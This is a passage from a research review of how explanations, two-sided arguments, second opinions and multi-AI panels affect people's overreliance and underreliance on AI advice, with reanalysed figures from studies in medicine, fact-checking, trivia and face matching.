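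For the experts, the program at first favoured the list of top guesses, perhaps because it was the easiest explanation to understand. After about 60 questions, it favoured highlighted words in the question most, then similar past questions, then the list. An earlier study of the same game found the same ranking. Showing these players rival answers may therefore have helped them less than pointing out the important clues, although the score also depended on speed and a list takes time to read.

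### Responding to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, varied what people saw according to how much they trusted the AI. In their experiments, participants worked through 30 problems each. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and this rating determined what they saw with the next problem.

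When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its prediction. When trust was above 8, it gave a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why its prediction might be wrong. For a diagnosis of bronchitis, the text might give reasons for bronchitis and then mention another condition that could explain the symptoms. When trust was from 5 to 8, people saw only the prediction and confidence.

The researchers chose these levels after observing how trust affected reliance. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. These figures, like the others from the experiments, cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

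Most experiments used a simulated AI, with 30 people per group answering two-option science questions and 20 doctors per group making diagnoses. Counter-explanations reduced overreliance at moments of high trust by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing them every time was less effective, possibly because people stopped reading them closely.

The researchers also tested both triggers together on the science questions, using the LLM Llama 3.1 with 30 people per group:

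| At moments of low or high trust | Prediction and confidence only | With trust-based explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Some of the benefit may have come from extra time rather than the explanations' content. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance when trust was high, even though they received no new information. In the experiment on supporting explanations, people had to wait 15 seconds before they could give a final answer.

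The method also depends on people rating their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from the history of right and wrong answers, but the estimates correlated only weakly or moderately with people's ratings (0.25 to 0.51) and were poor at detecting very high or low trust. High trust is also not necessarily a mistake, and if the AI is much more accurate than the user, showing a counter-explanation when trust is high could do more harm than good. The researchers suggest that future rules could also consider the user's confidence and the AI's.

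### Showing advice only on disagreement

Asking for advice is the simplest sign that a person may need it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 80 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. When advice was optional, participants requested it on 26.5% of trials. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from when they always saw advice, partly because they tended to follow the advice they requested even when it was wrong.

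In one condition of another experiment, with 86 people, participants answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted their answer. They could then change their answer, which they did 43.6% of the time. In a second condition, participants saw the prediction alongside every pair of photographs, and in a third they worked without advice. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

The accuracy figures below follow from the published shares of each type of decision:

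| | Prediction always shown | Prediction shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People were more accurate with either display than without advice, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays. With the disagreement trigger, people did significantly better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. This may seem surprising, since answering first should make people more independent, and people who saw wrong advice after answering correctly kept their answer 83.9% of the time.

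The problem was that people and the AI sometimes made the same mistake. On 25.6% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, the participant's first answer was the same wrong answer, so no advice appeared to prompt her to reconsider. A display that appears only when the person and the AI disagree can't correct these mistakes. A confidence threshold doesn't depend on the person's first answer, so it could flag some of them, but only those where the AI's confidence is low.

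## Arguments for and against the AI's answer

Srinivasan and Thomason's system added reasons why its prediction might be wrong when a user's trust was high. A two-sided explanation always gives such reasons, along with reasons why the prediction might be right. Bansal and colleagues had to write the competing arguments for the LSAT questions by hand. An LLM can now write both sides of almost any question in seconds, but the reader has to work out which side has the better argument.

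### How one model argues both sides

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT two prompts for each claim they wanted people to check. Both prompts began with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and the claim. In one, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the claim was true, and in the other, why it was false. They did not ask in either prompt which side was stronger.

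One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees baseball team, ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The paragraphs for and against the claim both cited Wikipedia and gave the right number of wins, and they differed only in ranking Torre third or fifth. Fifth was correct. Nothing in the writing showed which ranking ChatGPT had invented, and some participants chose the wrong side.

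Bad reasoning is easier to catch. When ChatGPT argued against the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons, it counted proposals for future missions as visits and said that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A careful reader can reject that argument without looking anything up.

For a true-or-false claim, an argument against "true" is also an argument for "false". With more possible answers, an argument against one may not support any particular alternative. For example, an argument against atopic dermatitis might be that the rash is in an unusual place. This gives the doctor a reason to doubt that diagnosis but doesn't suggest another. An argument for pityriasis rosea does suggest another, though that diagnosis may also be wrong.

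Arguments against a single answer can also be vague. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked an LLM why an AI's answer "might be correct" and "might be incorrect". In their example, the AI had correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The reasons in favour set out a derivation that a student could follow line by line. The reasons against listed mistakes that someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at an intermediate step, which would change the result to π²/4 + 2, but none that the AI had made. A reader who notices this has learned something, but a reader who can't follow the mathematics sees only objections that could apply to almost any calculation.

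In both studies, a single prompted LLM wrote the arguments for and against the AI's answer. Other designs take the dissent from a separately trained model or have the AI oppose the user's view.

### Checking claims with one side, both sides or the sources

Si and colleagues divided 80 online participants into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a game in which players write claims to fool one another. In the one-sided display, ChatGPT gave a verdict with an explanation, and the verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims where that verdict was right and claims where it was wrong, including for the groups that never saw it.

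| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided one raised accuracy by 21 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where the AI was right. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.009 and 0.008). By the break-even condition, two-sided explanations therefore lower overall accuracy if the AI is right more than 21/(21 + 14), or 60%, of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so they would lower accuracy by about six points, from 76% to 69%. A person who accepted every verdict would score 78%.

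The 60% figure is rough, because the groups were small and each person saw only four or five wrong verdicts on average. If the gain and the loss each shift by one standard error, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 40% to 76%. ChatGPT was right 59.5% of the time when Si and colleagues did not give it the Wikipedia paragraphs. Giving it those paragraphs raised its accuracy from about the break-even point for showing a second side to well above it.

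Seeing both sides doesn't seem to have made people better at telling the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. They gave the AI's answer less often when it was wrong, but also less often when it was right. The signal detection estimate used earlier for the bird photographs measures how far apart right and wrong verdicts seemed to people. It was 0.74 standard deviations with one-sided explanations and 0.76 with two-sided ones.

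They may have done so because they didn't know the AI's answer. The one-sided explanation included ChatGPT's answer, while the two-sided display gave two arguments without it. No group saw both arguments together with the answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding an argument from the effect of hiding the answer.

People who read the Wikipedia paragraphs did at least as well as those who read two-sided explanations. The same estimate for the paragraphs is 0.91. The two-sided group was six points less accurate where the AI was right and two points more accurate where it was wrong, though both differences could be due to chance. Taken at face value, they mean that two-sided explanations would beat the paragraphs only if the AI were right less than 25% of the time, and in that case reversing the AI's verdicts could give better results. However, people spent about 2.5 minutes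 on each claim with the paragraphs, compared with 1.0 minute with a one-sided explanation.

Participants also described how they chose between the two arguments. In 41.8% of the descriptions, they chose the side that seemed stronger. In another 26.9%, both arguments supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to make a case for the wrong one. For example, in response to a false claim about the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, ChatGPT acknowledged in both paragraphs that there was more than one sled. Si and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Because this clue depends on the LLM failing to follow its prompt, an LLM that follows instructions more reliably might give readers fewer such clues.

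### Hard science problems

Palod and colleagues wanted a task that would force people to depend on the explanation, so they gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems, each with an AI's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The AI was right on four. Each wrong judgement cost $0.25 of a $2.00 bonus.

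Five groups of 25 people saw different displays. One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw the AI's reasoning trace, the raw text the model produced while working towards its answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The other two groups saw explanations that another LLM wrote afterwards. One group's explanations gave only reasons for the answer, while the other's also gave reasons against it. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

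| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 60.4% |

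(Some of the published accuracies differ slightly from those implied by the acceptance rates.)

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided display genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People with the reasoning trace were just as accurate, and the gap between how often they accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was just as large. With the summary of the reasoning, people also accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, though Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided display with doing both. False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with none.

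The differences are also small for an experiment of this size. Each group made about 200 judgements. If we treat these as independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two groups is about five points, so even the 6.6-point advantage of the two-sided display over no explanation could easily be due to chance. The paper's main text includes no significance tests.

The two-sided display produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, as its designers intended. Compared with showing only reasons for the answer, it raised people's accuracy by 11.1 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 6.3 points when the AI was right. At these rates, the two displays would lead to equal accuracy if the AI were right about 64% of the time. This break-even point is close to the 60% from Si and colleagues' experiment, although the tasks and LLMs were very different. If people behaved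 the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be 66% accurate with both sides and 71% accurate with only the reasons in favour.

The trace may have done well because it was not written to persuade. Traces contain false starts and checks, and the one for the integral includes the line "But wait: Is that property always valid?" Participants found the trace helpful for understanding the AI's answer in only 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for one-sided reasons. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and were right 66.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% and 55.8% when they found it helpful. Muddled traces seem to have made participants more cautious about accepting the AI's answers.

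Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem themselves. Two-sided reasons most helped those who thought they might solve it with more time. They were right 64.0% of the time with both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem did slightly better with the trace than with the two-sided reasons (58.9% against 56.7%). This pattern would make sense if readers need some knowledge to judge between arguments, but the subgroups are too small to establish that.

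### Arguments for two rival answers

An LLM's arguments might fail because they are poor, but earlier experiments used skilled human writers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for one of two answers to a question about each. The writers could cite up to three short extracts from the story as evidence. They earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer, whether or not it was correct.

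One question asked what an alien ship was mainly concerned with. The correct answer was delivering its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. No bounty hunters appear in the story, but someone who had not read it could not be sure of that.

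The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer each question. All of them could open the story. Some had only the story, some also saw the extracts for both answers, and some saw both the extracts and the arguments. Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the extracts but no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments.

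The two writers had worked separately, so neither had responded to the other's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The 16 readers were the best performers among 32 in a pilot, and they now had five minutes per judgement and could decline to answer. The table shows their results after the rebuttals, or at the same stage for questions without arguments.

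| | Extracts only | Extracts, arguments and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive to decline: correct | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Weak incentive to decline: wrong | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| Strong incentive to decline: correct | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Strong incentive to decline: wrong | 13.7% | 13.3% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either incentive. Two raters gave them more than seven out of ten on average, so they weren't badly written. The raters also scored arguments for correct answers higher, but readers apparently couldn't use that difference in quality to improve their answers beyond what the extracts alone allowed.

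A second argument did help when a language model acted as the reader. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model judged 73.5% of easier questions correctly after seeing a case for one answer and 82.2% after seeing separate cases for both. On harder questions, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0%. Letting the two sides respond to each other raised it further, to 82.5% on easier questions and 65.7% on harder ones. The model's baseline was a single argument, which might be for the wrong answer, whereas Parrish and colleagues' readers started with evidence on both sides. This difference, along with the one between people and models, could explain why a second argument looked more useful here.

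### Opposing heatmaps for clinicians

The most favourable results for two-sided displays come from medicine. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested a design called Judicial AI, in which the clinician sees the case for each side, as a judge would, and receives no recommendation. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 difficult spinal X-rays. After recording a diagnosis and their confidence in it, they saw two heatmaps of the X-ray, one highlighting areas that supported a fracture and the other areas that supported no fracture. They could then change their answer.

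The researchers report that overall accuracy increased by 0.24. Experienced clinicians improved significantly on complex cases (*p* = 0.045), where confidence also rose (*p* = 0.034). Less experienced clinicians benefited less, perhaps because comparing two maps was too demanding. *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi's description of the wider project, gives the improvement among experienced clinicians as 0.99 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.47). An interval so far from zero would normally correspond to a *p*-value much smaller than 0.045, so the two figures probably come from different calculations.

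Every clinician went through the same two stages and no group saw a single recommendation, so the study can't show whether two maps are better than one piece of advice. No group looked at the X-rays again without maps either, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at a hard case. The result is still encouraging, because clinicians with relevant training could compare the maps with the X-ray, whereas Si and colleagues' two-sided group had no source to check against.

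Fregosi calls the maps "perorative" explanations, meaning that the designers built them to argue for a diagnosis, whether or not it is correct. In *A Frictional Design Approach*, an earlier plan to test the design on hate speech, Fregosi and Cabitza warned that the design could still bias people if the wrong side seemed more convincing.

The team has designed a larger study with the missing comparison. Clinicians and medical students diagnose five cases with a single recommendation, which is right 80% of the time, and five with two competing diagnoses. Half the participants get both diagnoses from one system, and the other half get each from a different system. Fregosi predicted that people would be more accurate with the single recommendation. She also suggested that two systems disagreeing might seem like normal disagreement between experts, while one system giving conflicting diagnoses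 might seem unreliable.

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza were still collecting data when they described the study's design in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025), and they do not appear to have published results since. Even with results, the study may not settle the question, because everyone does the single-recommendation cases first and practice could improve the later scores. One of the two competing diagnoses is also always correct, which a real system couldn't guarantee.

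### Explaining why the AI is unsure

A system can also give evidence for and against its verdict without making a case for either side, by showing which parts of the evidence made it more or less certain. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method for this that takes three steps:

1. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence and computes a probability for each verdict. The entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty.
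2. A program uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly it links words as it reads, to find connected phrases in the claim and the evidence. Another LLM labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. The three most important pairs go into a prompt that asks the model to explain how they affect its certainty.

In one example, the claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model classified the claim as false with only 31% certainty. One piece of evidence was an article whose headline denied that a professor had said this. The explanation listed the headline as a reason for more certainty because it contradicted the claim. It then listed words from the same headline, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as a reason for less certainty because they matched the claim. A reader who notices that the headline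 was denying those words can tell that the model's low certainty came from a misreading, not from a real conflict in the evidence. Someone reading quickly might just find the explanation contradictory.

These explanations follow the model's uncertainty only loosely. Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the text and checked whether the explanations were more likely to mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. They found weak correlations, between 0.005 and 0.102, though ordinary prompting produced negative ones. Separately, 12 people ranked three explanations of each verdict, two from versions of the new method and one from ordinary prompting. One of the two new explanations came first for overall quality 67.8% of the time. That is about the 67% expected by chance when two of the three explanations are new, though Sun and colleagues present it as a clear preference.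 The new method did somewhat better than chance on helpfulness (73%) and on avoiding repetition (76%).

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations change what people do. Confidence ratings from the same experiment appeared earlier in this report, cited from Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (July 2026). Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, along with the AI's verdict on each and how certain it was. Half of the verdicts were right. One group also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw neither. Everyone could click to open the two pieces of evidence. Participants then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

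| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |

People who saw the uncertainty explained used the verdict least, whether it was right or wrong, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used it (*p* = 0.16). The effect of explanation type also did not depend significantly on whether the verdict was right. Explaining the verdict did not produce the clear rise in overreliance that Si and colleagues had found.

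Access to the evidence may be the reason. In Si and colleagues' study, only the group that saw both a one-sided explanation and its sources could check one against the other, and that group was less misled, though not significantly so. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64% of people opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. In an early trial of the task, people judged whether each claim was true, with no time limit. They focused on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to get people to consider the AI more.

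Explanations also reduced how much of the evidence people read. Participants who saw no explanation opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw the verdict explained and 55% for those who saw the uncertainty explained.

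## A second answer from another model or person

A second model or a colleague can look at the same case and either agree or disagree with the first model. If they disagree, the user knows that at least one of them is wrong, even before she reads any argument. One model's best guess and runner-up always differ, so the difference between them doesn't indicate an error. A second source helps more when its mistakes differ from the first model's.

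### Why overlapping errors matter

Suppose two AIs each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 20 wrong. The number that both get wrong can be anywhere from 0 to 20. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for it:

Pr(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate AIs make the same errors. If both error rates are 20% and the correlation is 0.5, both AIs are wrong on 12% of the questions (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12).

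| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong | First AI's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4 | 32 | 6% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 72 | 12 | 16 | 14% | 40% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

A user who resolved every disagreement correctly and accepted every agreed answer would be right on 96, 88 or 80 of the questions.

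She can use disagreement between the two AIs to find the questions the first is more likely to get wrong, though not to tell which AI is right. Because the two are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, however much their errors overlap. The first AI is therefore right on only 50% of the questions where the second disagrees, compared with 80% of all the questions. By the earlier break-even formula, a warning on every question has to gain more than four points where the first AI is wrong for each point it loses where that AI is right, while a warning shown only on disagreements has to gain more than one.

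When the second source is weaker, disagreement is a less reliable sign that the first is wrong. If the second AI got 30 questions wrong instead of 20, with independent errors, the two would disagree on 38, and the first would be wrong on only 14 of those. A user who switched to the second AI's answer at every disagreement would end up with ten fewer correct answers.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

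When a question has more than two possible answers, two wrong AIs can reveal a mistake by disagreeing, but they often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 LLMs on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The mistakes that more accurate models still make are therefore harder to catch by asking another model.

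The overlap was larger still on a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this kind of overlap into a number of independent votes. By this measure, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* count as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. Nine LLMs from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on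 9.1% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, so people seem to share fewer mistakes. However, Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' shared answers that were counted as errors may not be wrong.

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether the model treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

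Checking models two at a time also doesn't show how often a whole group will fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models in a large collection missed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% implied by their pairwise correlations. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

### A second model that disagrees

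*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested how users are affected by seeing the reasons behind a second model's prediction. Participants had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. In an earlier study, people working alone had reached at most 62% accuracy. The main model, a simple word-based classifier, reached 87%, and the second model, a small neural network trained on the same reviews, reached 79%.

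The two models disagreed on 32 test reviews, about 10% of the total. From these the researchers chose 20, on which the main model was right 12 times and the rival therefore eight. They divided 178 people into four groups:

- One group saw only the main model's prediction.
- Another also saw the words that supported it.
- A third saw both of these, then the line "Another model predicts that this review is" real or deceptive, with that model's supporting words.
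- The last group saw the main model's prediction with its evidence on both sides, in two colours.

People who saw the rival model followed the main model's mistakes less often than people who saw one explanation (*p* < 0.001) and people who saw both sides from the main model (*p* = 0.009). The second comparison suggests that the source of the opposing evidence matters, but only the rival display stated an opposite prediction, so the wording may have mattered more.

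Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent reduces overreliance without making people less accurate. But if accuracy really stayed level, people must also have rejected more correct predictions. With an AI that is right on 12 of 20 reviews, a two-point rise in underreliance cancels out a three-point fall in overreliance. Participants in this group also reported the least trust in the AI. Every review they saw came with a disagreement, so the disagreement couldn't help them pick out the main model's errors. They had to judge from the highlighted words, which are weak evidence of whether a review is fake.

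In normal use, the rival's prediction would match the main model's on about 90% of reviews, so the researchers tried to train models that disagree more often. One method penalises the new model for matching the main one. With a strong penalty, disagreement rose from 8.7% to 16.6% of reviews, but the new model's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 80.7%, and it corrected slightly fewer of the main model's mistakes than before. These figures imply that the share of disagreements in which the new model was right fell from about 55% to 26%. Another method gives extra weight in training to examples that the main model got wrong. It raised disagreement by nearly as much and corrected more of the main model's mistakes (40.1% instead of 28.4%), with a smaller loss of accuracy.

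A designer can also produce dissent on any chosen review, by adding that review to the training data with the opposite label and training a new model. With only 320 training reviews, this reversed the prediction 91% of the time, and the new model was still 84.4% accurate overall. But such a model disagrees because someone made it disagree, so its dissent says nothing about whether the first prediction is wrong. Dissent would then appear beside predictions that are right 87% of the time, and to improve accuracy it would have to gain about seven points on the wrong ones for each point lost on the right ones. (A system that opposes an answer by design, as a devil's advocate does, faces the same problem.)

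### Second opinions, always or on request

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) gave people a second opinion without reasons. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. The second opinions came from nine online workers who had judged the same reviews without the AI. Three of these workers agreed with the AI on about 77% of the reviews, three on about half, and three on 30%.

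In the first experiment, 428 people saw either the AI's prediction alone or the prediction with one worker's answer. All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, and none significantly changed accuracy. When the second opinion came from the workers who agreed most with the AI, overreliance fell by about 12 points and underreliance rose by about six. Changes of that size improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time.

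The workers who agreed least with the AI had the largest effect, though they were poor advisers. The AI was wrong on only five of the 20 two-answer questions, so a worker who disagreed with it on 14 was wrong on at least nine and right at most 55% of the time. People followed the AI less when a second opinion contradicted it, whether or not the AI was correct, but they did not follow it more when a second opinion agreed than when they had none.

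Each review was 280 to 300 words long, but the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review. Most participants can't have read the reviews in full, so they probably used disagreement as a quick signal to distrust the AI. More careful readers might have used it as a reason to check the AI's prediction.

A second experiment, with 516 people, used the same workers' answers but told some participants that the answers came from another AI. This label made no significant difference. A real second AI might still have a different effect, because its mistakes might overlap with the first AI's in ways that the workers' did not. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than with the AI alone.

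In the last experiment, 336 people either had no access to second opinions or could request one by clicking a button. Having the button still increased underreliance and did not significantly reduce overreliance. Only 34% to 39% of the people who had the button ever used it. Lu and colleagues took the 31 users whose second opinions came from the high-agreement workers and matched them with similar people who had no button. Overreliance was 47% among these users and 61% among their matches, and underreliance was not significantly higher among the users. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance.

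This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments, but it comes from a small group who chose to ask, and people who ask may be more careful in ways the matching missed. They were also not very good at knowing when to ask, requesting an opinion on 50.6% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 46.5% of those it got right. When the opinions came from the low-agreement workers, people who asked became more sceptical of both right and wrong predictions. Asking therefore seems to help only if the adviser is reasonably good.

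### Panels of three and five AIs

With more than two sources, a user can see how many give each answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 260 people each make 50 predictions with help from one, three or five AIs. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, read each AI's prediction and explanation in turn, then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple model that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right (70%). Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

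Three AIs were better than one for predicting income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (a median of 68% against 64%), but not significantly better for reoffending. Five were not significantly better than one on any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three and 84% with five. But the AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped, making the majority less accurate than that.

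People were much more likely to follow a unanimous panel. The table covers the groups with three AIs, in cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority's.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the right answer, panel unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to the right answer, panel split | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept a right answer, panel unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
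| Kept a right answer, panel split | 60% | 75% | 65% |

When all three AIs were wrong about someone's income, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it about four times out of five. Following a unanimous panel can still be worthwhile, since it is right more often than a split vote. But after an initial disagreement, people's final accuracy on income was only slightly higher with a unanimous panel than with a split one (57% against 51%), and the differences on the other tasks were not significant. The researchers didn't assign agreement at random, and AIs tend to agree on easier cases, so differences between the cases may explain some of the contrast in the table.

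In the five-AI groups, people switched to the majority's answer less often when one AI dissented than when all five agreed, both on reoffending (38% compared with 67%) and on dating (42% compared with 65%). Tsuchiya and Baba regard this as relief from pressure to conform, but people could also have been making a mistake. If the AIs are equally accurate and their errors are independent, only the margin matters, so a four-to-one vote is as strong evidence as a three-to-nil vote. Yet on every task, people switched less after four to one than after three to nil. Three to two is also as strong as two to one, but people became more accurate only after two to one. They may have found five explanations confusing. However, the groups contained different people, and the AIs' errors weren't fully independent.

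The evidence that people felt pressured is weaker. Average ratings of pressure were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and no higher with panels than with one AI. People who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of the nine groups, which could be due to chance. Some people said following the majority was a sensible way to combine opinions, while others said they felt pressured by repeated similar views. In a further study with 88 people, giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed them.

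Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, separated agreement from evidence by deciding in advance which side each AI would take. Their 127 participants discussed claims in a group chat with three copies of the same LLM. In one condition, all three opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed and two supported the participant. In a third, the supporters switched sides one after the other. On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three opposed them, and least when only one did. Their confidence also rose quickly when all three opposed them. Participants whose supporters switched sides ended more confident than those with only one opponent.

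The researchers scripted the AIs' positions, so the number of AIs on one side wasn't evidence that it was right. Participants facing three opponents also read more opposing arguments, so the number of opponents may not be the only cause of the effect. Some participants suspected coordination when the AIs sounded repetitive or scripted, and held more firmly to their own view.

Splitting one AI's advice into parts doesn't create independent sources either. In their car-price experiment, Mishra and colleagues also tested showing people separate advice based on each type of data the AI used. People's accuracy was 63.1% with the separate advice and 61.8% with overall advice alone. Adding explanations to the separate advice raised it to 66.9%. The displays changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

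### Trivia teams with two AI teammates

The best results came from people who knew the subject. In the tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. For each part of a bonus question, the team agreed on an initial answer, saw two AIs' answers with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

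| | Right |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

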